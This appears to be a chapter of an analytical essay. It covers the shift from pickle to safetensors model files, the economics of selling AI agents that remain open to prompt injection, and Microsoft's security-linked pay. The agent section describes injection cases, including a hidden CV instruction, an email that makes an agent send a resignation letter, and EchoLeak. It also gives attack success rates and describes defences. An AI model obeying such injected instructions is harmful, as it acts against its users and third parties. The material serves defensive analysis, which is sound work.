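Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and had been modified in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these were accepted requests from the tool. Hardly any uploaders of old models had converted them themselves. Of those who accepted, 98.7% kept the pickle file too, so anyone whose software still looked for it could go on loading it. The sample probably overstates how many uploaders accepted, because accepting a request in 2024 counted as a modification and could bring a neglected repository into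 the study.

PyTorch made pickle files less dangerous to load. Since late 2022 it has offered a restricted loader, which carries out a pickle file's instructions but blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list. Users had to turn it on themselves until PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released that January. PyTorch called the change an important security measure that would break compatibility with some existing files. A user whose file no longer loads can approve more functions one at a time or switch the protection off with a single setting.

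Changing a default changes which choice takes effort, though not who bears the loss from an attack. Before version 2.6, a user who had never heard of the problem ran whatever instructions a file contained. Now she has to override the default to take that risk, after seeing an error message that describes it. PyTorch's developers later applied the same idea to models that come with their own code. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the library used to download and run such code from untrusted repositories with only a warning, and now requires the user to confirm first.

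The restricted loader has had its own flaws. OSV's *PyTorch*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one that let a malicious file run code in PyTorch versions before 2.6. PT Security's *CVE-2026-24747* describes another, which the developers fixed in version 2.10. Safetensors files contain no instructions, so the loader doesn't have to decide which ones are safe.

In April 2026 Hugging Face transferred the safetensors trademark, code repository and governance to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. The transfer may reassure competitors reluctant to depend on a format that one company controls. Hugging Face was also working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors inside PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's technology chief for AI called safetensors a "de facto standard" for distributing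 models in *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026). He was welcoming a new project to his own organisation, so counts of model files are better evidence of the format's adoption.

### How much pickle is left

Kellas and colleagues counted the file formats in popular repositories ten times over about two years, most recently in March 2025. In October 2026, Qin, Li and colleagues published *DITTO*, which includes a count of newer repositories.

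| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories covered | All with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | Those created from July 2025 to June 2026, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads |
| Number of repositories | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| How they recognised pickle | By the ending of the file name | By the ending, then by the Hub's scan result or their own test |
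| Share containing pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The 2025 figure for pickle's share, 45%, covers every popular repository, including many from before safetensors existed, while the 2026 figure, 9%, covers only new ones. The two figures therefore don't show that pickle's share fell that far in about a year. Older repositories can keep pickle's overall share high for years after most new ones have stopped using it.

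The methods also differ. A file whose name ends in ".bin" may or may not contain pickle. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files with endings that suggested pickle and accepted 8,859 as pickle because the Hub's pickle scanner had returned a valid result for them. They checked the rest, for instance by loading them on an isolated system, and found that 580 did not need pickle. Counting by file name alone would have overstated their number of pickle files by about 6%, which is probably far too little to explain the gap.

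Some of the difference may also have nothing to do with safetensors. Many people now share language models in GGUF, a format for running them quickly, and those models might never have been pickle files. To measure the change properly, someone would have to apply the same method to new repositories from several years.

In March 2025, repositories that offered both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, but users of the transformers library would normally have loaded the safetensors copy. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million, and their users had no safe copy to choose. Kellas and colleagues report that these pickle-only repositories made up 21% of the total, but they also give a count of 4,553, which would be 27% of 16,661. The true share may therefore be higher, unless the 4,553 comes from a different count. Pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most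 downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain why safetensors copies were missing.

### Why some models stay on pickle

People had used the conversion tool on about 35,000 repositories by the time Casey and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Uploaders had accepted only 13.9% of its requests and left 83.5% open. An open request doesn't necessarily mean that the uploader objected, since they may have stopped looking at the repository years ago. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% of requests in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Uploaders accepted 93% of requests from Hugging Face's own staff.

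To learn the developers' reasons, the researchers read the 27 requests on which people had left at least two comments. The main concern was whether the converted model still behaved like the original. Some developers reported files that crashed or failed to load, and others reported worse results. One criticised the tool and questioned the point of the format. Twenty-seven discussions is a very small sample, and people with problems are more likely to comment. Casey and colleagues worry that safetensors might be altering the weights, but the complaints can't show this, because a faulty conversion or a mistake in the loading program could cause the same problems. Even so, the uploaders' caution makes sense, because users will complain to them if a converted model is broken, whereas an attack through the old file would mainly harm other people.

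The restricted loader cannot open some of the models still available only as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues tried to examine the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and succeeded with 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model called a function outside the loader's approved list, so the loader would not open it. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the unapproved functions came from well-known libraries, including transformers.

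One affected library was flair, which analyses text. The restricted loader could not open any of the 18 flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested, so flair's maintainers switched the protection off in their own code. Anyone who loaded a model through flair then lost the protection without choosing to. The maintainers' decision is understandable, because users complain immediately when a popular model stops working, while an attack may never happen.

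The security company HiddenLayer treated a setting of this kind in flair as a vulnerability. According to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2026), the company emailed the maintainers in December 2025, had no reply by 8 January, wrote again in February and published the flaw two weeks later. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3071 (GCVE-0-2026-3071)*, a public record of the flaw, lists every version from 0.4.1 onwards as affected. Publication may put some pressure on the maintainers, but it doesn't make the old models work with the restricted loader.

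By contrast, the developers of onnxruntime, a Microsoft tool for running models, changed some of their programs to prefer the restricted loader, according to SemanticDiff's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*. This was presumably easier because the files those programs load contain little besides weights.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for models that need more functions than the restricted loader allows. It reads a library's source code, works out which functions the library's models should need, and blocks all others. In a test on 252 harmless models, PickleBall opened 201 and the restricted loader opened 157. Both stopped all 84 malicious models, and PickleBall added only about 2% to the loading time. It opened 17 of the 18 models for the flair library but only 15 of the 51 for a popular image-recognition library, so users of the latter would still be tempted to switch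 the protection off.

### Scanners and their false alarms

Hugging Face also scans pickle files on the Hub and shows a warning if it finds anything suspicious. Most scanners look for the names of functions that an attacker might use, but legitimate models sometimes use the same functions, so a scanner can flag a harmless file. It can also miss a malicious file that uses a function not on its list.

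| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues cover only files that the scanner processed, and ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of the files it was given.

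False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because few files are malicious. If one file in a thousand were malicious, a scanner that flags 28.7% of harmless files would raise about 287 false alarms for every real attack, and users would soon learn to ignore it. The Hub's own labels also produce false alarms. Among the popular new files with scan results, 2,998 carried a "caution" label and 21 an "unsafe" one. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. The Hub's scanning may still catch attacks, since a file known to be malicious is unlikely to stay popular for long and so would rarely appear in this sample.

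DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, relies on a language model to assess how a file uses a suspicious function. At its false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about seven of the same thousand files. However, the test favored DITTO because it included files that Qin and colleagues had collected while looking for weaknesses in the older scanners. The result also depends on the language model. With a different one, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

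Even when a warning is accurate, the downloader still has to investigate it. To establish that one flagged flair model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its instructions and then the library's source code. Every careful user would have to repeat that work, but a single uploader can spare them all by switching to safetensors.

### Why the safe format spread

Safetensors files load faster than pickle files, so even people who didn't care about security could have a reason to switch. Few defences have this advantage. In the adoption condition, faster loading turns the lost performance into a gain, so a developer could benefit from switching even if she would lose nothing in an attack.

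Speed alone was probably not enough to make people switch. Safetensors was already faster in 2023 and 2024, yet most uploaders of old models did nothing until someone sent them a finished conversion, and often not even then. The low share of pickle among new repositories is consistent with defaults having caused much of the shift, although nobody has separated their effect from that of speed. A few organisations could set those defaults. Hugging Face ran the largest hub and a leading library, so it could change what thousands of uploaders did without persuading each of them. It also stood to gain more from a safer Hub than any single uploader did, which made it easier to justify building the format and helping to commission an audit.

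The change has lasted so far. The transformers library no longer has the old saving option, so uploaders who use the library would now need extra effort to return to pickle. People are more likely to switch off the restricted loader when it stops a model from working, as flair's maintainers did. Developers would probably also resist adversarial training as a default, because it requires more computation and reduces accuracy.

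## AI agents sold before prompt injection is solved

A safetensors file is safe to open because it contains no instructions. Developers can't protect an AI agent in the same way, because an agent has to follow instructions to be useful. It also reads web pages, emails and shared documents, and anyone who can write in these can add their own instructions. Companies sell agents without a complete defence against such instructions, leaving users with part of the remaining risk.

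### One stream of text

Engineers solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can read or change the records by typing part of a command. The remedy is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The program around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model may do so. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions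 inside it, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He advises firms not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI takes a similar view of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and use websites where the user is logged in. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one of the company's tests, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

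Selling an AI agent that is still vulnerable to prompt injection can make sense, since the agent may save its users more than attacks cost them. That depends on how often attacks succeed and who bears the loss.

### How often attacks succeed

In July 2026 Anthropic published results for its own models and its rivals' on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main figures:

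| Model | Developer | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of success. That is low for one user, but an attacker can put the same text where many agents will read it. If a million agents read it and each had a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 2,000 would.

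Retrying helps attackers. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others.

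Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

By July the results for browsers were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the result would be consistent with up to about 2.3% of them being exploitable. Real attackers will also look for situations the testers didn't think of.

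Developers' own tests are hard to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol read through its tools. The 20% in Anthropic's table is for different attacks and allows 15 attempts. A customer's chance of suffering a breach also depends on how often criminals try, so neither figure measures it.

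### Training the model or restricting the agent

To make Atlas harder to fool, OpenAI trained another model to attack it. The attacking model proposes an injected text, receives a simulated record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that work. It can send the improved model to every customer at once, as it did for all Atlas users in December 2025.

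Developers also put filters and other safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted its attempts. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

These defences can make an agent less useful. Researchers often measure this on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or inviting a colleague to a chat group, and 27 attacker goals. *PromptArmor* (2025) excluded from its comparison defences such as SecAlign, which train the model to resist prompt injection. The stated reason was that models trained this way had become worse at following instructions and did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack.

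Large developers may have overcome much of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a model that is more capable than Opus 4.8 and more resistant to prompt injection. But so much changes between two models that nobody outside the company can tell how capable Opus 5 would have been without the extra resistance.

Simpler defences vary widely in what they cost. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent, apparently running on GPT-4o, completed while under attack:

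| Defence | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| A detector that looks for injected text | 32.0% |
| Marking fetched text as data ("spotlighting") | 66.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% |

The detector roughly halved the number of completed tasks, probably because blocking a suspicious document also removes information the task requires. Repeating the request adds almost no overhead and seems to bring the model back to its task. The table doesn't show how many attacks each defence stopped. Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark itself. In one task, the injected text replaces the bill the user wants paid, so no defence could help the agent pay it.

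All these methods leave some chance that the model will obey an attacker. David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model produces. One rule is that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, defends against prompt injection by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, which cannot use any tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against a set of rules before anything leaves the system. An injected instruction can't add a step because the model that plans the steps never receives it, but false information in a document can still mislead the user.

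CaMeL works less well when the next step depends on what a document contains, and it requires developers to supply more documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, explains that an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output to work out its format, whereas CaMeL's planning model has to write the code for reading it in advance. Agents using CaMeL did reasonably well on two benchmarks only after the researchers described every tool's output. They regard this as a modest task, done once for each set of tools. If the tool's maker did it, every deployer would benefit, but the maker would gain as little as an uploader did from converting a model file.

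A hypothetical example shows when restricting an agent is worth the cost. Suppose a restricted agent completes five fewer tasks in every hundred, and each task is worth $2 to the deployer. The restriction then costs $100,000 per million tasks. If one task in 10,000 contains an injection and the unrestricted model follows 4% of them, the restriction prevents four successful attacks per million tasks. It pays for itself only if each attack would cost the deployer more than $25,000. If better training lowers the 4% to 0.2%, that threshold rises to $500,000.

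Better training therefore gives deployers less reason to restrict their agents. But deployers consider only their own losses, so if users bear 90% of the damage, a deployer using the weaker model will restrict the agent only when a typical attack does more than $250,000 in total damage.

### Who can act and who pays

| | What they can do | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model, add filters, publish test results | Reputation and customers |
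| Deployer | Limit tools and permissions, require approval, keep logs | Its own data, customers, penalties |
| User | Log out of accounts, give narrow instructions, check requests for approval | Money, emails, files |
| People whose messages the agent can read | Almost nothing | Privacy |

OpenAI both develops and deploys Atlas, so it controls the model and its permissions. But it also asks users to protect themselves by keeping the agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows it, and by avoiding broad requests such as telling it to deal with all their email. The agent asks for confirmation before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

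These precautions limit the damage but make the agent less helpful. For example, an agent logged out of an email account can't answer the email. Users also have to choose the protection themselves, as they did with PyTorch's restricted loader before 2025. Fortune (2025) described another feature, Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user watching while the agent works on sensitive sites, so the agent saves the user less time.

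Approval requests work best when they are rare and show exactly what will happen. Anyone who saw the resignation letter before it went out would have stopped it. But if an agent asks 20 times a day and each request takes five seconds to check, the user spends about ten hours a year checking. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $200, so checking is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that in expected losses each year. Users who approve everything may therefore be acting as rationally as those who ignore advice to read every web address, but the vendor can still point out that the user approved the action.

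Contracts between companies also divide responsibility. For instance, Anthropic's usage policy sets requirements for deployers that use its models in high-risk settings. Some of this division is sensible, because a deployer may know better than Anthropic what its agent can access. The people whose messages are in a user's inbox have not signed these contracts, and they bear their own losses unless a law makes someone liable to them.

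### A developer and its competing customers

Deployers depend on the developer to train the model, and the developer will invest more if it can charge them for the result. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this as a game between one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. They act in this order, and everyone knows what happened before:

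1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to add to the developer's investment.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Accidents cost the deployers money through penalties and lost reputation. For each unit that a deployer sells, its cost is

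c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's investment, including a baseline of one unit that costs nothing, and k is the deployer's investment. The number b measures how much poor safety costs, a covers the other costs, and β measures how quickly investment reduces accidents. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the developer's general training helps less with a particular deployer's task than the deployer's own data would. As Tsoy notes, this is mathematically the same curve as one of Gordon and Loeb's, applied to accidents instead of breaches.

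Tsoy solves the game backward from the last step. Lower costs let a deployer sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals, so each deployer wants a certain total level of safety, K. The developer provides n^ρ of this, and the deployer adds the remaining K − n^ρ, or nothing if n^ρ already reaches K. A safer model leaves deployers with less to spend on safety, so the developer can charge a higher fee for it. But the two sides split the saving when they bargain, so the developer stops investing while further investment would still benefit them jointly.

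Suppose there are ten deployers, ρ is one half, a unit of investment costs $1 no matter who makes it, and each deployer wants a safety level of 8. The developer receives half of what its investment saves the deployers. These numbers are again invented.

| | Developer's choice | Cheapest for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's investment (n) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Safety this gives each deployer | 2.5 | 5 |
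| Safety each deployer adds | 5.5 | 3 |
| Total cost | $60.25 | $54 |

The product is equally safe in both cases, but the industry pays about 12% more when the developer invests too little, because ten deployers separately do work that the developer could have done once.

The outcome would be worse if deployers couldn't compensate for a developer's underinvestment in security. A company that rents a model can limit what the model does but usually can't retrain it to resist injection, so the developer's investment may determine how resistant the model is. Even then, Tsoy finds only that the developer may invest too little. Competition among deployers encourages investment, since each will pay something for safety that wins customers from its rivals.

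A minimum standard for the developer raises its investment. A high enough standard for the deployers' products raises the deployers' investment without reducing the developer's. In the example, if a rule required the developer to invest 25 units, the developer would spend an extra $18.75 and recover $12.50 in higher fees, leaving it $6.25 worse off, while the deployers together would gain $12.50. The industry as a whole would benefit, but the developer would have a reason to oppose the rule. A much stricter rule could make the developer leave the market, and strict rules for deployers could make them stop using the model.

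Tsoy also finds that shifting part of the deployers' liability to the developer changes neither side's investment if they negotiate over safety as well as fees, because the developer charges more to compensate. A contract clause that moves losses between the two companies may therefore matter less than one that moves losses to the user, who has no part in the negotiation.

The model covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, which become predictably rarer as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy counts adversarial training among the possible investments, but the game has no attacker who searches for the remaining weaknesses. It also assumes that investing in safety never makes the product less useful, but restricting an agent does.

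### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is less reassuring about minimum standards. In its model, a developer and a deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in safety, and the deployer adds to it. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution.

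If they share the revenue equally, their model gives these results:

| Minimum standard | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.49 slightly reduces safety, even though the product already exceeds it, because it guarantees that the deployer will do the work if the developer does none. The developer then contributes nothing and keeps its half of the revenue, while the deployer continues with almost no profit. Stricter standards for both companies double safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

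Tsoy attributes the difference to the cost curve in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer can neglect safety after agreeing on its share of the revenue. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it earns less if its AI is less safe. Tsoy's model is closer to the case of a deployer that tests a finished AI system before buying it, and Laufer and colleagues' is closer to that of a deployer that commits to a developer's future systems. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies.

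### What has moved vendors

The developer Tsoy describes earns more from a safer model only because deployers know how safe it is. In practice, deployers often know little about how well a model resists prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in spring 2026. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use and, for several of them, showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, Meta published one benchmark of agent tasks, and Google published no injection results. A developer with good results has an obvious motive to publish them, so buyers could reasonably treat missing results as a bad sign.

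Published scores may have encouraged improvement, but the evidence is weak. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months later. Anthropic publishes more of these figures than its rivals, so it has more to gain from improving them. OpenAI's rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI updated its own injection results for GPT-5.6 ten days after Anthropic published its comparison, but the timing doesn't show that the comparison prompted the update.

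Public demonstrations have made the problem harder to ignore. Soon after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change what its agent did, according to Fortune (2025). Brave, a rival browser company, had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser and warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. OpenAI strengthened Atlas in December, but said attacks found by its own automated testing had prompted the update. The demonstrations may have made that testing more urgent, though logged-out mode and Watch Mode already existed when the first demonstrations appeared.

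Evidence that business customers have forced changes is weaker still. VentureBeat says companies need to know injection rates before they buy, but that doesn't show that any company refused to buy without them. Large customers could ask for test results on the tasks they plan to automate, with repeated injection attempts and their own permissions. They could also require the developer to pay when an injection succeeds, but by Tsoy's reasoning the developer would then charge them a higher fee.

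## Tying staff pay to security

A company can also try to improve security by tying staff pay to it. Microsoft began doing this in 2024, after hackers read the email of senior American officials. The effects at Microsoft are hard to interpret, and the best controlled evidence on such bonuses comes from a university course.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and private experts, called the intrusion preventable. The hackers had obtained a signing key, the secret Microsoft's login system uses to mark the digital passes it gives users, which let them forge passes. The key belonged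 to Microsoft's consumer service, but the business email system also accepted it because of a second flaw.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. That year, after a large cloud outage, it stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had finished a system for replacing them automatically. Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it.

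The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, because it had bought a premium licence that included a detailed log of who opened which mailbox. British victims had no such log, which made it harder for investigators to check what had happened. Microsoft was thus charging extra for logs that customers needed to detect Microsoft's failures. The board recommended that cloud companies include these logs at no extra charge, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped charging for them.

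The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked, although the board's account of them relies largely on what these competitors told it. The board recommended that Microsoft consider putting security improvements ahead of new features, and that cloud companies create internal incentives for security. Bill Gates had already told all Microsoft staff in 2002 to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features, but the board concluded that the company had drifted away from this.

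In June 2024 ProPublica reported a more direct conflict between security and sales. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he had warned colleagues for years about a flaw in a login product that let intruders forge credentials. He said managers feared that admitting the flaw would hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud contracts. Russian hackers later exploited the flaw in the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority, and that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus.

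### What Microsoft promised its staff

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023 and added incentives in 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July 2024 a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on security. A board committee would judge the results. Security also became an item in every employee's performance review, which managers consider when deciding on raises and promotions.

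Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. An early test came less than three weeks later, when Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of a user's screen so that an AI system can search them. Researchers then showed that intruders could easily read the stored pictures. Microsoft postponed the release to rework the feature, but only after outsiders had embarrassed it by exposing the inadequate protection.

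Executives' bonuses are small compared with the rest of their pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus in fiscal 2024 because of cyberattacks on the company, but his total pay still rose by more than 60% (Pringle, 2024).

| Nadella's pay | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | $5.2 million | $9.6 million | $10.3 million |
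| Stock awards | about $71 million | $84.2 million | $77.5 million |
| Total | $79.1 million | $96.5 million | $90.6 million |

The 2025 figures come from Coacci (2025) and HCAMag's *Microsoft CEO's pay hits $96.4 million in FY25*. The 2026 figures come from Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which relies on the Seattle Times.

*Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*, a secondhand summary of Microsoft's filing, reports that security first counted towards the company's executive pay in fiscal 2025. It gives Nadella's scores as 117% of target for financial results and 151.67% for operational ones. These scores are consistent with his bonus if its target was $7.5 million, weighted 70% to financial results and 30% to operational ones. If security made up a third of the operational part and scored as well as the rest, Nadella received about $1.1 million for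 security, or 1.2% of his total pay.

A 1.4% fall in Microsoft's share price would reduce the value of his 2025 stock awards by the same percentage. Stock awards can reward him for security if investors expect the company to lose business after breaches. But they also reward him for launching a profitable product early, even if customers later bear most of the loss from a flaw in it.

Nadella's total pay fell in fiscal 2026 because he received less stock, although his cash bonus rose. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes the lower pay to the games division, which missed its targets while the other divisions met or beat theirs. The totals don't show what he received for security that year, or whether the board still used security as a separate measure.

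In 2026 Microsoft's cloud division announced larger stock awards for its best performers and tougher reviews for those who fall short, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. The effect on security will depend on how managers define performance. If they mainly reward new AI features, the larger awards could give staff more reason to build those features than to meet a security goal in the same review.

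### Progress reports and new flaws

In September 2024 Microsoft said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative. In April 2025 it said it had moved the system that signs consumer passes onto better-isolated machines. It also said that a single, hardened piece of software now checked 90% of the passes its main business login system issued for Microsoft's own applications. Both changes address weaknesses the review board had described.

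Serious flaws kept appearing in Microsoft's products, including its AI products. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after an earlier patch proved incomplete. That month the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw in Microsoft's business login system that could have given him control of almost any customer's accounts. Microsoft fixed it within days and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection sent by email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

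We cannot tell from the progress or the flaws whether pay changed anyone's behaviour. The new pay rules applied to all senior executives at once, so there is no comparison group. Around the same time, Microsoft also reassigned thousands of engineers and faced public criticism and pressure from its largest government customer, any of which could have produced the same improvements. More reported flaws may mean that the products became less safe, or that more people were looking for flaws.

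Microsoft also chooses the goals in its own progress reports, and its own directors rate the executives. The directors have a reason to take security seriously, because a major breach could hurt shareholders, but a low rating would be a public admission of failure. The review board might have checked the results from outside, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### An experiment with software students

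*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a security bonus on 84 software students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Each team built a multiplayer game with an Android app and a server program. Eight teams could earn bonus points for improving their results on security scanners, and six for improving general code quality. Both groups could earn up to 20 points on top of a possible 200, enough to raise the final mark by one grade. Both also received the same scan reports, so better information could not explain any difference between them.

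The course had three stages, called sprints. After each, three scanners searched the code for patterns that often indicate a weakness. The researchers divided the number of issues found by the number of lines of code to get the issue density. In the second and third sprints, each member of a team in the security group earned

points = 10 × (1 − new density / old density)

and nothing if the density rose. Halving the density was therefore worth five points. The students did not know this formula, but they knew that removing every issue would earn the full bonus.

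The median density was 0.05 issues per line in the security group and 0.08 in the other. In the main statistical model, the security bonus was associated with an average density about 30% lower, with a wide margin of error of roughly 3% to 50%. If the bonus had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.034). The difference was no longer statistically significant when Rass and colleagues accounted for the sprint and whether the code belonged to the app or the server. With only 14 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect in such a detailed comparison.

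But a more serious problem is that the two groups already differed in the first sprint, before anyone could earn a bonus. The following averages are calculated from the paper's regression results:

| Issues per 1,000 lines | Sprint 1 (no bonus) | Sprint 2 | Sprint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, security bonus | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| Server, quality bonus | 105 | 60 | 56 |
| App, security bonus | 102 | 63 | 87 |
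| App, quality bonus | 217 | 134 | 113 |

For app and server together, density fell from 68 to 50 in the security group and from 169 to 83 in the quality group. The teams without a security bonus improved more, though they had more to fix. The security teams may have been careful from the start because they knew a bonus was coming. However, a team that wanted to earn points for improvement would have gained nothing from a clean first sprint.

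Programming language may explain some of the gap. Detekt, one of the three scanners, checks only Kotlin code and looks mainly for poor quality. In a small trial before the experiment, it found 69 and 67 issues in two Kotlin projects but only three in a Java project. All the apps in the experiment were in Kotlin, while 11 of the 14 servers were in Java. If most of the three Kotlin servers belonged to the quality group, that alone could have made that group's servers look much less secure.

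Rass and colleagues cite as further evidence for the bonus the higher average "improvement ratio" of servers in the security group, 4.91 against 2.73. But the paper defines this ratio as the new density divided by the old, so any value above 1 means the code got worse. The reported averages may use the inverse, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant anyway.

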